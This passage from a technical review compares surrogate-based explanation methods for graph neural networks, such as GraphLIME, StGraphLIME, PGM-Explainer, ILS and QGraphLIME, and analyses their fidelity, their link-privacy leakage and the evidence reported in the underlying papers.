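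If Olatunji and Funke used GraphLIME's raw scores as mask values, part of its low fidelity comes from the scale of those scores. RDT-Fidelity multiplies each feature by its mask value and fills the remainder with noise. Zorro's masks contain only zeros and ones, but a GraphLIME score of 0.06, used directly, would keep 6% of the word and replace 94% with noise. Olatunji and Funke describe GraphLIME's explanation as a set of features, which suggests that they used zeros and ones, but they do not describe how they converted the scores.

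### Why the faithfulness scores disagree

In the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, GraphLIME had the lowest unfaithfulness of all methods on Cora. The two results are compatible because the tests change different parts of the input.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Olatunji and Funke |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | The target's own | Those of every node the network uses |
| Replacement | Zero | Random values |
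| Size of explanation on Cora | Nominally a quarter of the vocabulary | Equivalent to 2.4 words |
| Score | Distance between class probabilities | Share of runs with the same label |
| Network | GraphSAGE | Two-layer graph convolutional network |
| GraphLIME on Cora | 0.001 (0 is best) | 0.19 (1 is best) |

The first difference matters most. In a two-layer graph convolutional network where every paper has four neighbours and all weights are set to 1, as in the chain example, the target's own words reach its output by five routes, one through its own row and one through each neighbour. Each route has a weight of 1/25, so the target's words carry 20% of the total weight. A test that hides words only in the target leaves the other 80% unchanged. GraphSAGE weights a node's own features separately, so the share will differ, but the neighbours' words still reach the prediction.

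The two scores differ widely in the earlier six-paper example. GraphLIME selected "population", which the network ignored, yet this wrong explanation got a perfect score of 0 when the test masked only the target's own words. Random replacement also changes "mutation" in the three papers linked to the target, and the label stays the same only if at least one of them contains the word. If "mutation" occurs in 10% of random inputs, the fidelity is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 0.27. An explanation that listed "mutation" would get a perfect score on both tests, so only random replacement distinguishes it from the wrong one.

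In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark on Cora, GraphLIME scored 0.001 and random features scored 0.002, so GraphLIME's score is not strong evidence. Olatunji and Funke's test lacks a random baseline, but it covers the words that supply most of the information. Their result is the better guide to whether GraphLIME's few words account for a paper's label on Cora, and it suggests that those words usually do not.

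### Explanations of linked nodes

Olatunji and Funke then tested whether linked nodes have more similar explanations than unlinked ones. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a random linked pair is more similar than a random unlinked pair, with ties counting as half. The last row compares the nodes' features instead of their explanations.

| AUC | Cora | CoraML | Bitcoin | CiteSeer | Pubmed | Credit |
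|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.765 |
| Gradient | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.681 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.861 |
| Features alone | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.535 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.720 |

GraphLIME's 0.505 on Cora is odd. Papers that share a neighbourhood should get nearly the same list, and linked papers share much of theirs. Suppose a linked pair has a selected word in common with probability p, an unlinked pair with probability q, and all pairs with a common word count as equally similar. Then

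$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p - q)$$

and 0.505 means that p exceeds q by only one percentage point. Simply naming each paper's topic would do far better. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, which comes up again below, gives Cora's homophily as 0.81, and with seven equally common topics the same formula yields an AUC of 0.83. GraphLIME's lists on Cora evidently did not contain the same typical words for papers on the same topic, even when one paper cited the other. That is a poor result for a method whose selected features are supposed to represent a neighbourhood.

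GraphLIME's explanations were shorter on CiteSeer than on Cora, with an entropy of 0.65, equivalent to 1.9 words, yet they reached an AUC of 0.703, so short lists do not explain the gap between the two citation graphs. Olatunji and Funke also suggest that datasets with few features reveal less, but GraphLIME's highest AUC was on Credit, a subset of the Credit defaulter data with 13 features. CiteSeer has fewer links than Cora, 2.8 per paper against 4.0, which may partly explain the gap between them. It may contain more small, isolated groups whose members have exactly the same neighbourhood and therefore the same GraphLIME data.

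Gradients behave differently because they are long lists of numbers that depend closely on the class. In a one-layer network without a nonlinear step, the gradient of a class's output is that class's column of weights times a constant, so the gradients of all papers with the same predicted label point in the same direction. In a two-layer network, the gradient also depends on which hidden values are above zero, and these will often be the same for linked papers because the network combines many of the same words for each.

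An explainer can reveal links without being faithful. On Cora, gradients revealed the most about links but had a fidelity of 0.23, while GNNExplainer had a fidelity of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.537. Olatunji and Funke also tried a defence that randomly adds and removes words. On Cora, it expanded Zorro's lists from the equivalent of six words to about 370 and kept three quarters of the original words. The AUC fell from 0.871 to about 0.56, but fidelity fell only to 0.84. GraphLIME's low AUC therefore doesn't prove that its explanations are bad. The evidence against them is their low fidelity and the lack of overlap between the lists for papers that should have had similar ones.

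### Explanations with added noise

*Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that on homophilic graphs GraphLIME reveals more about the links than gradients do, but under strong heterophily it reveals less. In this study, the publisher adds random noise to every score before release. The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more noise.

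The study trains a model to recover links from the noisy explanations. These are its AUC values for ε = 5:

| | Homophily | GraphSAGE: GraphLIME | GraphSAGE: gradient | Convolutional: GraphLIME | Convolutional: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.705 | 0.670 | 0.717 | 0.736 |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.709 | 0.560 | 0.573 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.683 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 0.801 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.592 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 0.570 |
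| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.472 | 0.819 |

The results fit the claim about homophilic graphs only with GraphSAGE, where GraphLIME's lead is at most 0.036 and the standard deviation between runs was 0.02 to 0.04. With the graph convolutional network, the type that Olatunji and Funke used, gradients revealed more than GraphLIME on all three citation graphs. The evidence for heterophilic graphs is stronger. On IMDB, a graph of films, the gap is 0.347 with the convolutional network but only 0.023 with GraphSAGE.

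The paper attributes GraphLIME's lead to its use of neighbours. Its proof assumes that combining a node's neighbours raises the ratio of each score to the noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of neighbours. This does not follow for GraphLIME, because the publisher adds the noise after GraphLIME has computed its scores, so averaging over neighbours cannot reduce it. More neighbours do not make the scores larger either. With $\rho = 0.1$, no score can exceed 0.9, whatever the size of the neighbourhood.

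The noise is also large enough to ruin the explanation for its reader. With ε = 5, δ = 0.00001 and scores that can change by at most 1 in total, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} = 0.97$$

On Cora, about 250 words with a true score of 0 would then get a noisy score above 0.9. The formal guarantee is still weak, since $e^5$ is about 148.

When the same kind of model received Cora's features with added noise, but no explanations, its AUC was 0.826 or 0.853, depending on the version. Both are higher than GraphLIME's results. Most of what the trained model recovers may therefore come from its information about the graph and not from the words GraphLIME selects.

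Noise also explains most of the change since 2022. Comparing noisy gradient explanations on Cora without a trained model gave an AUC of 0.534, down from the 0.984 that Olatunji and Funke found without noise. GraphLIME's AUC had almost no room to fall and was 0.520. The 2026 networks also had three layers instead of two, and the paper sets GraphLIME's neighbourhood by the number of layers. Three-hop neighbourhoods overlap more, which could make GraphLIME's explanations of linked nodes more alike.

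An intermediate case supports this reading. In *ReconXF*, Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra (2025) added noise to the features and labels but left the explanations unchanged. With a trained model, their AUC on Cora was between 0.94 and 0.97 for gradients and about 0.56 for a method they call GLIME, which is probably GraphLIME. They describe it as a linear surrogate fitted to perturbed features, but two of its scores on noise-free CiteSeer data, 0.862 and 0.571, are identical to those Olatunji and Funke reported for GraphLIME. If GLIME is GraphLIME, using a trained model does not by itself eliminate the difference between gradients and GraphLIME, and gradients lose their lead only when the explanations themselves contain noise.

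The 2026 paper advises publishers with homophilic graphs to prefer gradients to surrogate methods for privacy, at any noise level. This advice must be wrong for GraphLIME on Cora when the noise is small enough, because gradients reveal almost every link when there is no noise, while GraphLIME reveals almost none.

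## Surrogates that explain nodes, edges and whole graphs

The most common objection to GraphLIME is that it selects features but not nodes or links. Yuan and colleagues add that it can't directly explain networks that label whole graphs. They argue that structure matters because the nodes in some graphs carry no information of their own, so only the pattern of links can determine the label. In biochemistry, they add, a molecule's function often depends on particular groups of atoms. Toyokuni and Yamada call the lack of node explanations "a major limitation of GraphLIME". Yamada also co-wrote the original 2020 paper, in which Huang and colleagues listed the search for important subgraphs as future work.

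GraphLIME's feature explanations are useful for citation graphs, where someone who wants to know which words led to a paper's label has little use for a list of cited papers. They do not help with graphs whose nodes all have the same features, because every feature column is then constant and GraphLIME gives every feature a score of zero.

Even in a citation graph, a full explanation may need to include both a feature and a node. In the earlier six-paper example, the network labelled paper 3 "Genetic Algorithms" because paper 2, which is linked to it, contains "mutation". The explanation should include both the word "mutation" and paper 2, but GraphLIME's explanation included neither.

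One way to add structure is to encode it in the features. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) does something similar for knowledge graphs, which store facts as relations between pairs of entities. It uses HSIC Lasso to select logical clauses typical of a predicted relation's surroundings. In the six-paper example, a new column could record whether any linked paper contains "mutation". This column would match the predictions exactly, but "population" already does, so the two would tie.

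GraphLIME also cannot score a paper by whether it is present in the graph. It uses only one graph, which contains all six papers, so each paper's presence column is constant. Scoring nodes this way requires copies of the graph with some nodes missing.

### StGraphLIME

Toyokuni and Yamada's StGraphLIME (Structural GraphLIME) makes such copies and is designed for networks that label whole graphs. It scores nodes by their presence as follows.

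1. It makes 200 copies of the graph and deletes a few random nodes from each.
2. It runs the network on the copies and the original, and records the class probabilities.
3. For each node, it builds a table of 201 rows and columns, with a 1 where two graphs both contain the node or both lack it, and a 0 elsewhere.
4. It uses HSIC Lasso to approximate the table of predictions with the node tables, and returns the nodes with the highest scores.

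Deleting links instead of nodes gives scores for links, and adding noise to the nodes' features shows whose features matter.

Because the deletions are random, a node that the network ignores can match the predictions only by chance. In the six-paper example, there are 32 ways to delete some, all or none of the other five papers, and paper 3 keeps its label in exactly the copies that contain paper 2. With a penalty of 0.1, the same procedure would give paper 2 a score of 0.9 and the other four a score of 0. This correctly identifies paper 2 but doesn't show which word in it mattered.

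StGraphLIME comes in three versions, which differ in their penalties on the node scores $\alpha_v$. The L1 version uses the ordinary Lasso penalty. The other two use

$$\text{group: } \lambda\sum_{\pi}\sqrt{\sum_{v\in\pi}\alpha_v^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fused: } \lambda\sum_v \alpha_v + \mu\sum_{(u,v)\in E}|\alpha_u-\alpha_v|$$

where each $\pi$ is a group of nodes, such as those on one random walk, and E is the set of links. The group penalty makes it cheaper to select nodes from the same group. Two nodes with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 cost 0.5 if they share a group and 0.7 if they don't. The fused penalty charges for differences between linked nodes, so it favours connected clusters with similar scores.

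Toyokuni and Yamada tested the method mainly on artificial graphs where they knew the correct explanation. In the first test, a network distinguished cycles (rings of nodes) from wheels (rings with an extra hub node linked to every other node), and the explainer had to find the hub. In the second, each graph joined two of these shapes, and its label was positive if at least one was a wheel. The explainer had to find both hubs in graphs made of two wheels. In the third, it had to find the single link that connected two rings. SubgraphX, one of the baselines, searches for an important connected subgraph.

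| Share of graphs | One hub ranked first | Both hubs in top 2 | Both hubs in top 6 | Connecting link in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StGraphLIME, L1 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StGraphLIME, group | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| StGraphLIME, fused | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| SubgraphX | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

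The design of the test with two hubs almost guarantees that some of the baselines fail. SubgraphX always returns a connected subgraph, so it can't return only the two separate hubs. GNNExplainer scores links, and Toyokuni and Yamada gave each node the score of its most important link. The node at the other end of a hub's most important link therefore always scores at least as high as the hub.

Toyokuni and Yamada chose StGraphLIME's penalties on small graphs where they knew the correct nodes or links, which a real user would not know. For two hubs, the best L1 penalty was $10^{-8}$, which is close to no penalty. For one hub, the best fused penalty had $\lambda = 1$, which would make every score zero in the published formula, so the software must have scaled the objective differently.

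Two hubs are harder to find than one because either is enough for a positive label. If the network follows the labelling rule, its prediction changes only when both hubs are missing. Toyokuni and Yamada deleted four nodes from each copy, so with two wheels of 8 nodes, both hubs are missing from 5% of copies, or about 10 of the 200. Each hub's squared correlation with the prediction is then 0.16, compared with 1 for a single decisive hub. With two wheels of 16 nodes, the prediction changes in only two or three copies.

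Toyokuni and Yamada acknowledge that larger graphs are harder. They estimate that removing all accidental patterns could take on the order of $2^n$ copies for a graph with n nodes, or 65,536 copies for 16 nodes. Memory use also rises with the square of the number of copies.

On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, StGraphLIME did better than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but SubgraphX did best. Toyokuni and Yamada expect their method to do poorly when a network's prediction doesn't depend on a distinct pattern in the graph, and note that many other explainers have the same weakness.

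### Bayesian networks and linear models

Vu and Thai (2020) designed *PGM-Explainer* to show how nodes act together. Their surrogate is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. They repeatedly pick random nodes and replace their features with the average over the graph. For every node that can affect the target, they record whether its features changed and whether the model's prediction for it changed. They then use statistical tests on pairs of nodes to remove nodes unrelated to the target, and search for a diagram that fits the remaining data without too many parameters.

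The output contains more information than a list of scores. In one example, the diagram gives a 47.2% probability that the target has its predicted role if the reader knows nothing about the nodes around it, and 65.8% if the reader knows the state of one particular node.

Vu and Thai prove that their filter keeps every node needed to predict the target's state if some Bayesian network exactly represents the dependencies in the data. That condition fails for exclusive or, where the prediction changes if exactly one of two nodes has altered features. If each node has an even chance of being altered, the pairwise tests would remove both. HSIC Lasso has the same limitation, but it is more surprising in Vu and Thai's method, which is meant to show interactions.

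The evidence for PGM-Explainer on real graphs is weak. On Bitcoin-Alpha, 87.3% of the accounts in its top three counted as correct, against 37.5% for GNNExplainer. An account counted as correct if it had given the target a non-negative rating, whether or not the network used that rating. Ten people also scored PGM-Explainer's explanations of handwritten digits higher than those of two other methods, which shows that the explanations looked sensible to them. Yuan and colleagues object that PGM-Explainer still ignores links.

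Heidari, Taslakian and Rabusseau (2023), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks Using Interpretable Local Surrogates*, use a simpler model. Their method, ILS, leaves the links alone and adds Gaussian noise to every feature of every node. It then fits a linear model that can use the features of at most K nodes:

$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(Y^{(t)} - \langle W, X^{(t)}\rangle\big)^2 \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero rows in } W$$

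$X^{(t)}$ contains the noisy features in sample t, $Y^{(t)}$ is the network's output for them, and each row of W contains one node's coefficients. Finding the best K nodes is NP-hard, so ILS adds them greedily, one at a time. It returns the K nodes and can explain predictions for nodes, links or whole graphs. (Heidari and colleagues write that GraphLIME handles only graph-level tasks, which is the wrong way round.)

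The tests of ILS used six artificial graphs, each a large random graph or tree with small shapes such as houses or grids attached. The network predicts each node's position in its shape, and the correct explanation is the rest of the shape. The table gives the percentage of correct nodes that each method found. "Gradient" is a baseline that shifts one node's features slightly and measures the change in the output.

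| | BA-House | BA-Community | BA-Grids | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grids | BA-Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILS | 98.7 | 95.5 | 98.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 99.7 |
| Gradient | 99.5 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 99.8 |
| PGM-Explainer | 97.9 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.5 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 73.3 |

ILS is the best of these four on three graphs, but the gradient baseline beats it on the other three and is never more than 3.4 points behind. Similar scores are to be expected, because a linear model fitted to small random changes mostly recovers the gradient of the network's output. The surrogate therefore adds little here over the gradient baseline, which is much faster to compute.

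ILS did badly when the label of a whole graph depended on its shape. Heidari and colleagues attached either a house or a wheel of five nodes to random graphs, with 40 nodes in total, and trained a network to distinguish the two. ILS found 44.3% of the correct nodes, against 49.1% for the gradient baseline. It found 96.6% in a second task, where the output was the sum of the features in the attached shape. Adding noise to features works less well when the output depends on links, which the noise never changes. Using the network's first or second hidden layer as input raised ILS's result on the first task to 54.3% or 58.8%, respectively, but the method then no longer treats the network as a black box.

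These tests also assume that the network uses the whole shape. Vu and Thai found that on some similar graphs the network could identify a node's role from only part of its shape, so an explainer can score lower for leaving out a node the network didn't use.

### A second neural network as the surrogate

*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) uses a graph convolutional network as its surrogate. Starting from the target, it builds random connected subgraphs by following each link with a fixed probability. It records the original network's prediction for each subgraph, trains the surrogate to reproduce these predictions, and then learns a mask that keeps the links that the surrogate's prediction depends on.

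Yuan and colleagues object that the surrogate is no easier to understand than the original. Each approximation also adds error, and they see no need for a second network when a mask could explain the first one directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the mask has to be readable. They also want to explain models that provide no gradients, which GNNExplainer cannot do. In one test, they explain a model that uses weighted logical rules, where a trainable surrogate has a clear purpose. For an ordinary graph neural network whose gradients are available, the objection seems right.

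RelEx's results are inconclusive. On an artificial graph of trees and grids, its better version identified the correct links with an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.567 for GNNExplainer. Both scores are not far above chance. On the model with logical rules, a version of RelEx reached an AUC of 0.708.

Later methods also explain a substitute network. DnX and FastDnX train a simple linear graph network to imitate the original across the whole graph, then extract important nodes or links from it. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of chemical data, warns that such explanations are faithful to the substitute and may get worse on tasks involving rings of atoms, where the substitute may fail to imitate the original. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute because masked graphs differ from the graphs the original network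 was trained on, which makes its gradients unreliable. The method alternates between finding an explanation and training the substitute on the resulting weighted graphs, and the paper reports better explanations on several benchmarks. This substitute handles masked graphs better, but a reader still needs evidence that it uses the same parts of the graph as the original.

Some surrogates return features along with structure. GraphSVX hides random nodes and features. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) describes how it then fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the explanation. Li and colleagues' HiSE handles graphs with several kinds of relation. For each kind, it fits a weighted Lasso to the predictions and returns separate feature scores for every class. The scores can show that a word matters through one relation and not another, but they do not identify which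 neighbour matters.

### Surrogates that disagree

*QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) extends StGraphLIME to quantum graph neural networks. Measuring a quantum system gives random results, so the same graph can get different predictions. QGraphLIME makes copies of the graph with random nodes deleted, runs the network several times on each copy, and fits many HSIC surrogates instead of one. It reports how often each node appears in a surrogate's top k and how widely that node's scores vary.

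Jena and colleagues also derive how many surrogates are enough. If they are independent, then

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

surrogates estimate the distribution of one result, such as a class probability, to within $\epsilon$ everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, m is 185. The guarantee covers only the spread of the results. If every surrogate favours the wrong node, more surrogates will just confirm the mistake.

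The tests repeat the wheel and cycle experiments on graphs of up to 16 nodes. When a graph had one hub, every surrogate ranked the hub among the top nodes, and the combined ranking always put it first. When a graph had two hubs, the combined ranking put both in the top two 90% of the time, but a typical hub was among the top nodes in only 24% of L1 surrogates and 18% of group surrogates. Reporting this disagreement between surrogates is useful because the combined ranking alone would look almost as reliable as it did for one hub.

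The two-hub results are hard to reconcile with each other, however. The hubs' average score was 0.83 times that of the other nodes with L1 and 0.43 times with the group penalty. If both hubs had the highest average scores in 90% of graphs, the mean ratio would be at least 0.9. Jena and colleagues don't report the spread of these ratios, so the ratios may describe a single graph. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests even the main results come from about ten graphs.

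The fidelity scores raise another doubt. By the paper's definition, deleting the top nodes should change the predictions, but with one hub they stayed the same 96% of the time. The two fidelity columns appear reversed in a later table, but swapping them in the main table would lower the figure only to 84–87%, still far too high for a network that relies on the hub.

Other choices mattered mainly for graphs with two hubs. Running the quantum network once per copy, as StGraphLIME does, reduced the share of these graphs with both hubs in the top two from 90% to 40% with the L1 penalty and to 30% with the group penalty. In a separate test of the group penalty, the share was 80% at penalty strengths of 0.01 or less and 10% at 0.1 or more. These results support weaker penalties, although the paper's text recommends stronger ones.

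### The cost of changing the graph

GraphLIME's main advantage over LIME was its use of real nodes. Most of the methods here give that up to score nodes or links. Toyokuni and Yamada warn that deleting parts of a graph can produce inputs unlike the training data and so lead to misleading explanations. When they explained predictions for molecules, they therefore added noise to features instead of deleting atoms. But noise can also be unrealistic. Every feature is 1 in the six graphs that Heidari and colleagues used to test explanations of node predictions, so the networks were never trained on the values that ILS gives them.

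This matters more for molecules, where removing a carbon atom from a ring may leave an impossible structure, than for citation graphs, where a paper with one fewer citation is still ordinary. Unfamiliar inputs do not always ruin an explanation. In StGraphLIME's test with one hub, the network had seen only wheels and cycles. Deleting two nodes from a wheel never left either shape, yet the method still found the hub almost every time. That network had a very simple pattern to detect, so the result may not extend to molecules.

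In a citation graph, a user could combine the two kinds of explanation. They would first delete papers to find that paper 3's predicted label depends on paper 2, then delete words from paper 2 to find that the label depends on the word "mutation".

| Method | Local data | Surrogate | Output | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | Real nodes near the target | HSIC Lasso | Features | Can select features the network ignores |
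| *From Latent to Lucid* | Surroundings of entity pairs | HSIC Lasso | Logical clauses | Can miss clauses that matter only jointly |
| HiSE | Weighted nodes for each relation | Weighted Lasso | Features per relation and class | Linear; does not single out neighbours |
| StGraphLIME | Copies with deletions or noise | HSIC Lasso | Nodes, links or groups | Needs many copies when several nodes matter |
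| PGM-Explainer | Copies with altered node features | Bayesian network | Nodes and conditional probabilities | Ignores links; can miss exclusive or |
| ILS | Copies with noisy features | Linear model using K nodes | Nodes | Weak when the label depends on shape |
| GraphSVX | Copies with hidden nodes and features | Weighted linear regression | Nodes and features | Hidden parts can make inputs unrealistic |
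| RelEx | Random connected subgraphs | Graph convolutional network | Links and nodes | Surrogate is hard to interpret |
| DnX, FastDnX | The original network's predictions on the whole graph | Linear graph network | Nodes or links | Explains the substitute |
| Chen and colleagues | Reweighted graphs | Second graph network | Subgraph | Explains the substitute |
| QGraphLIME | Copies with deletions, run repeatedly | Many HSIC surrogates | Nodes or links, with their disagreement | Tested only on small artificial graphs |
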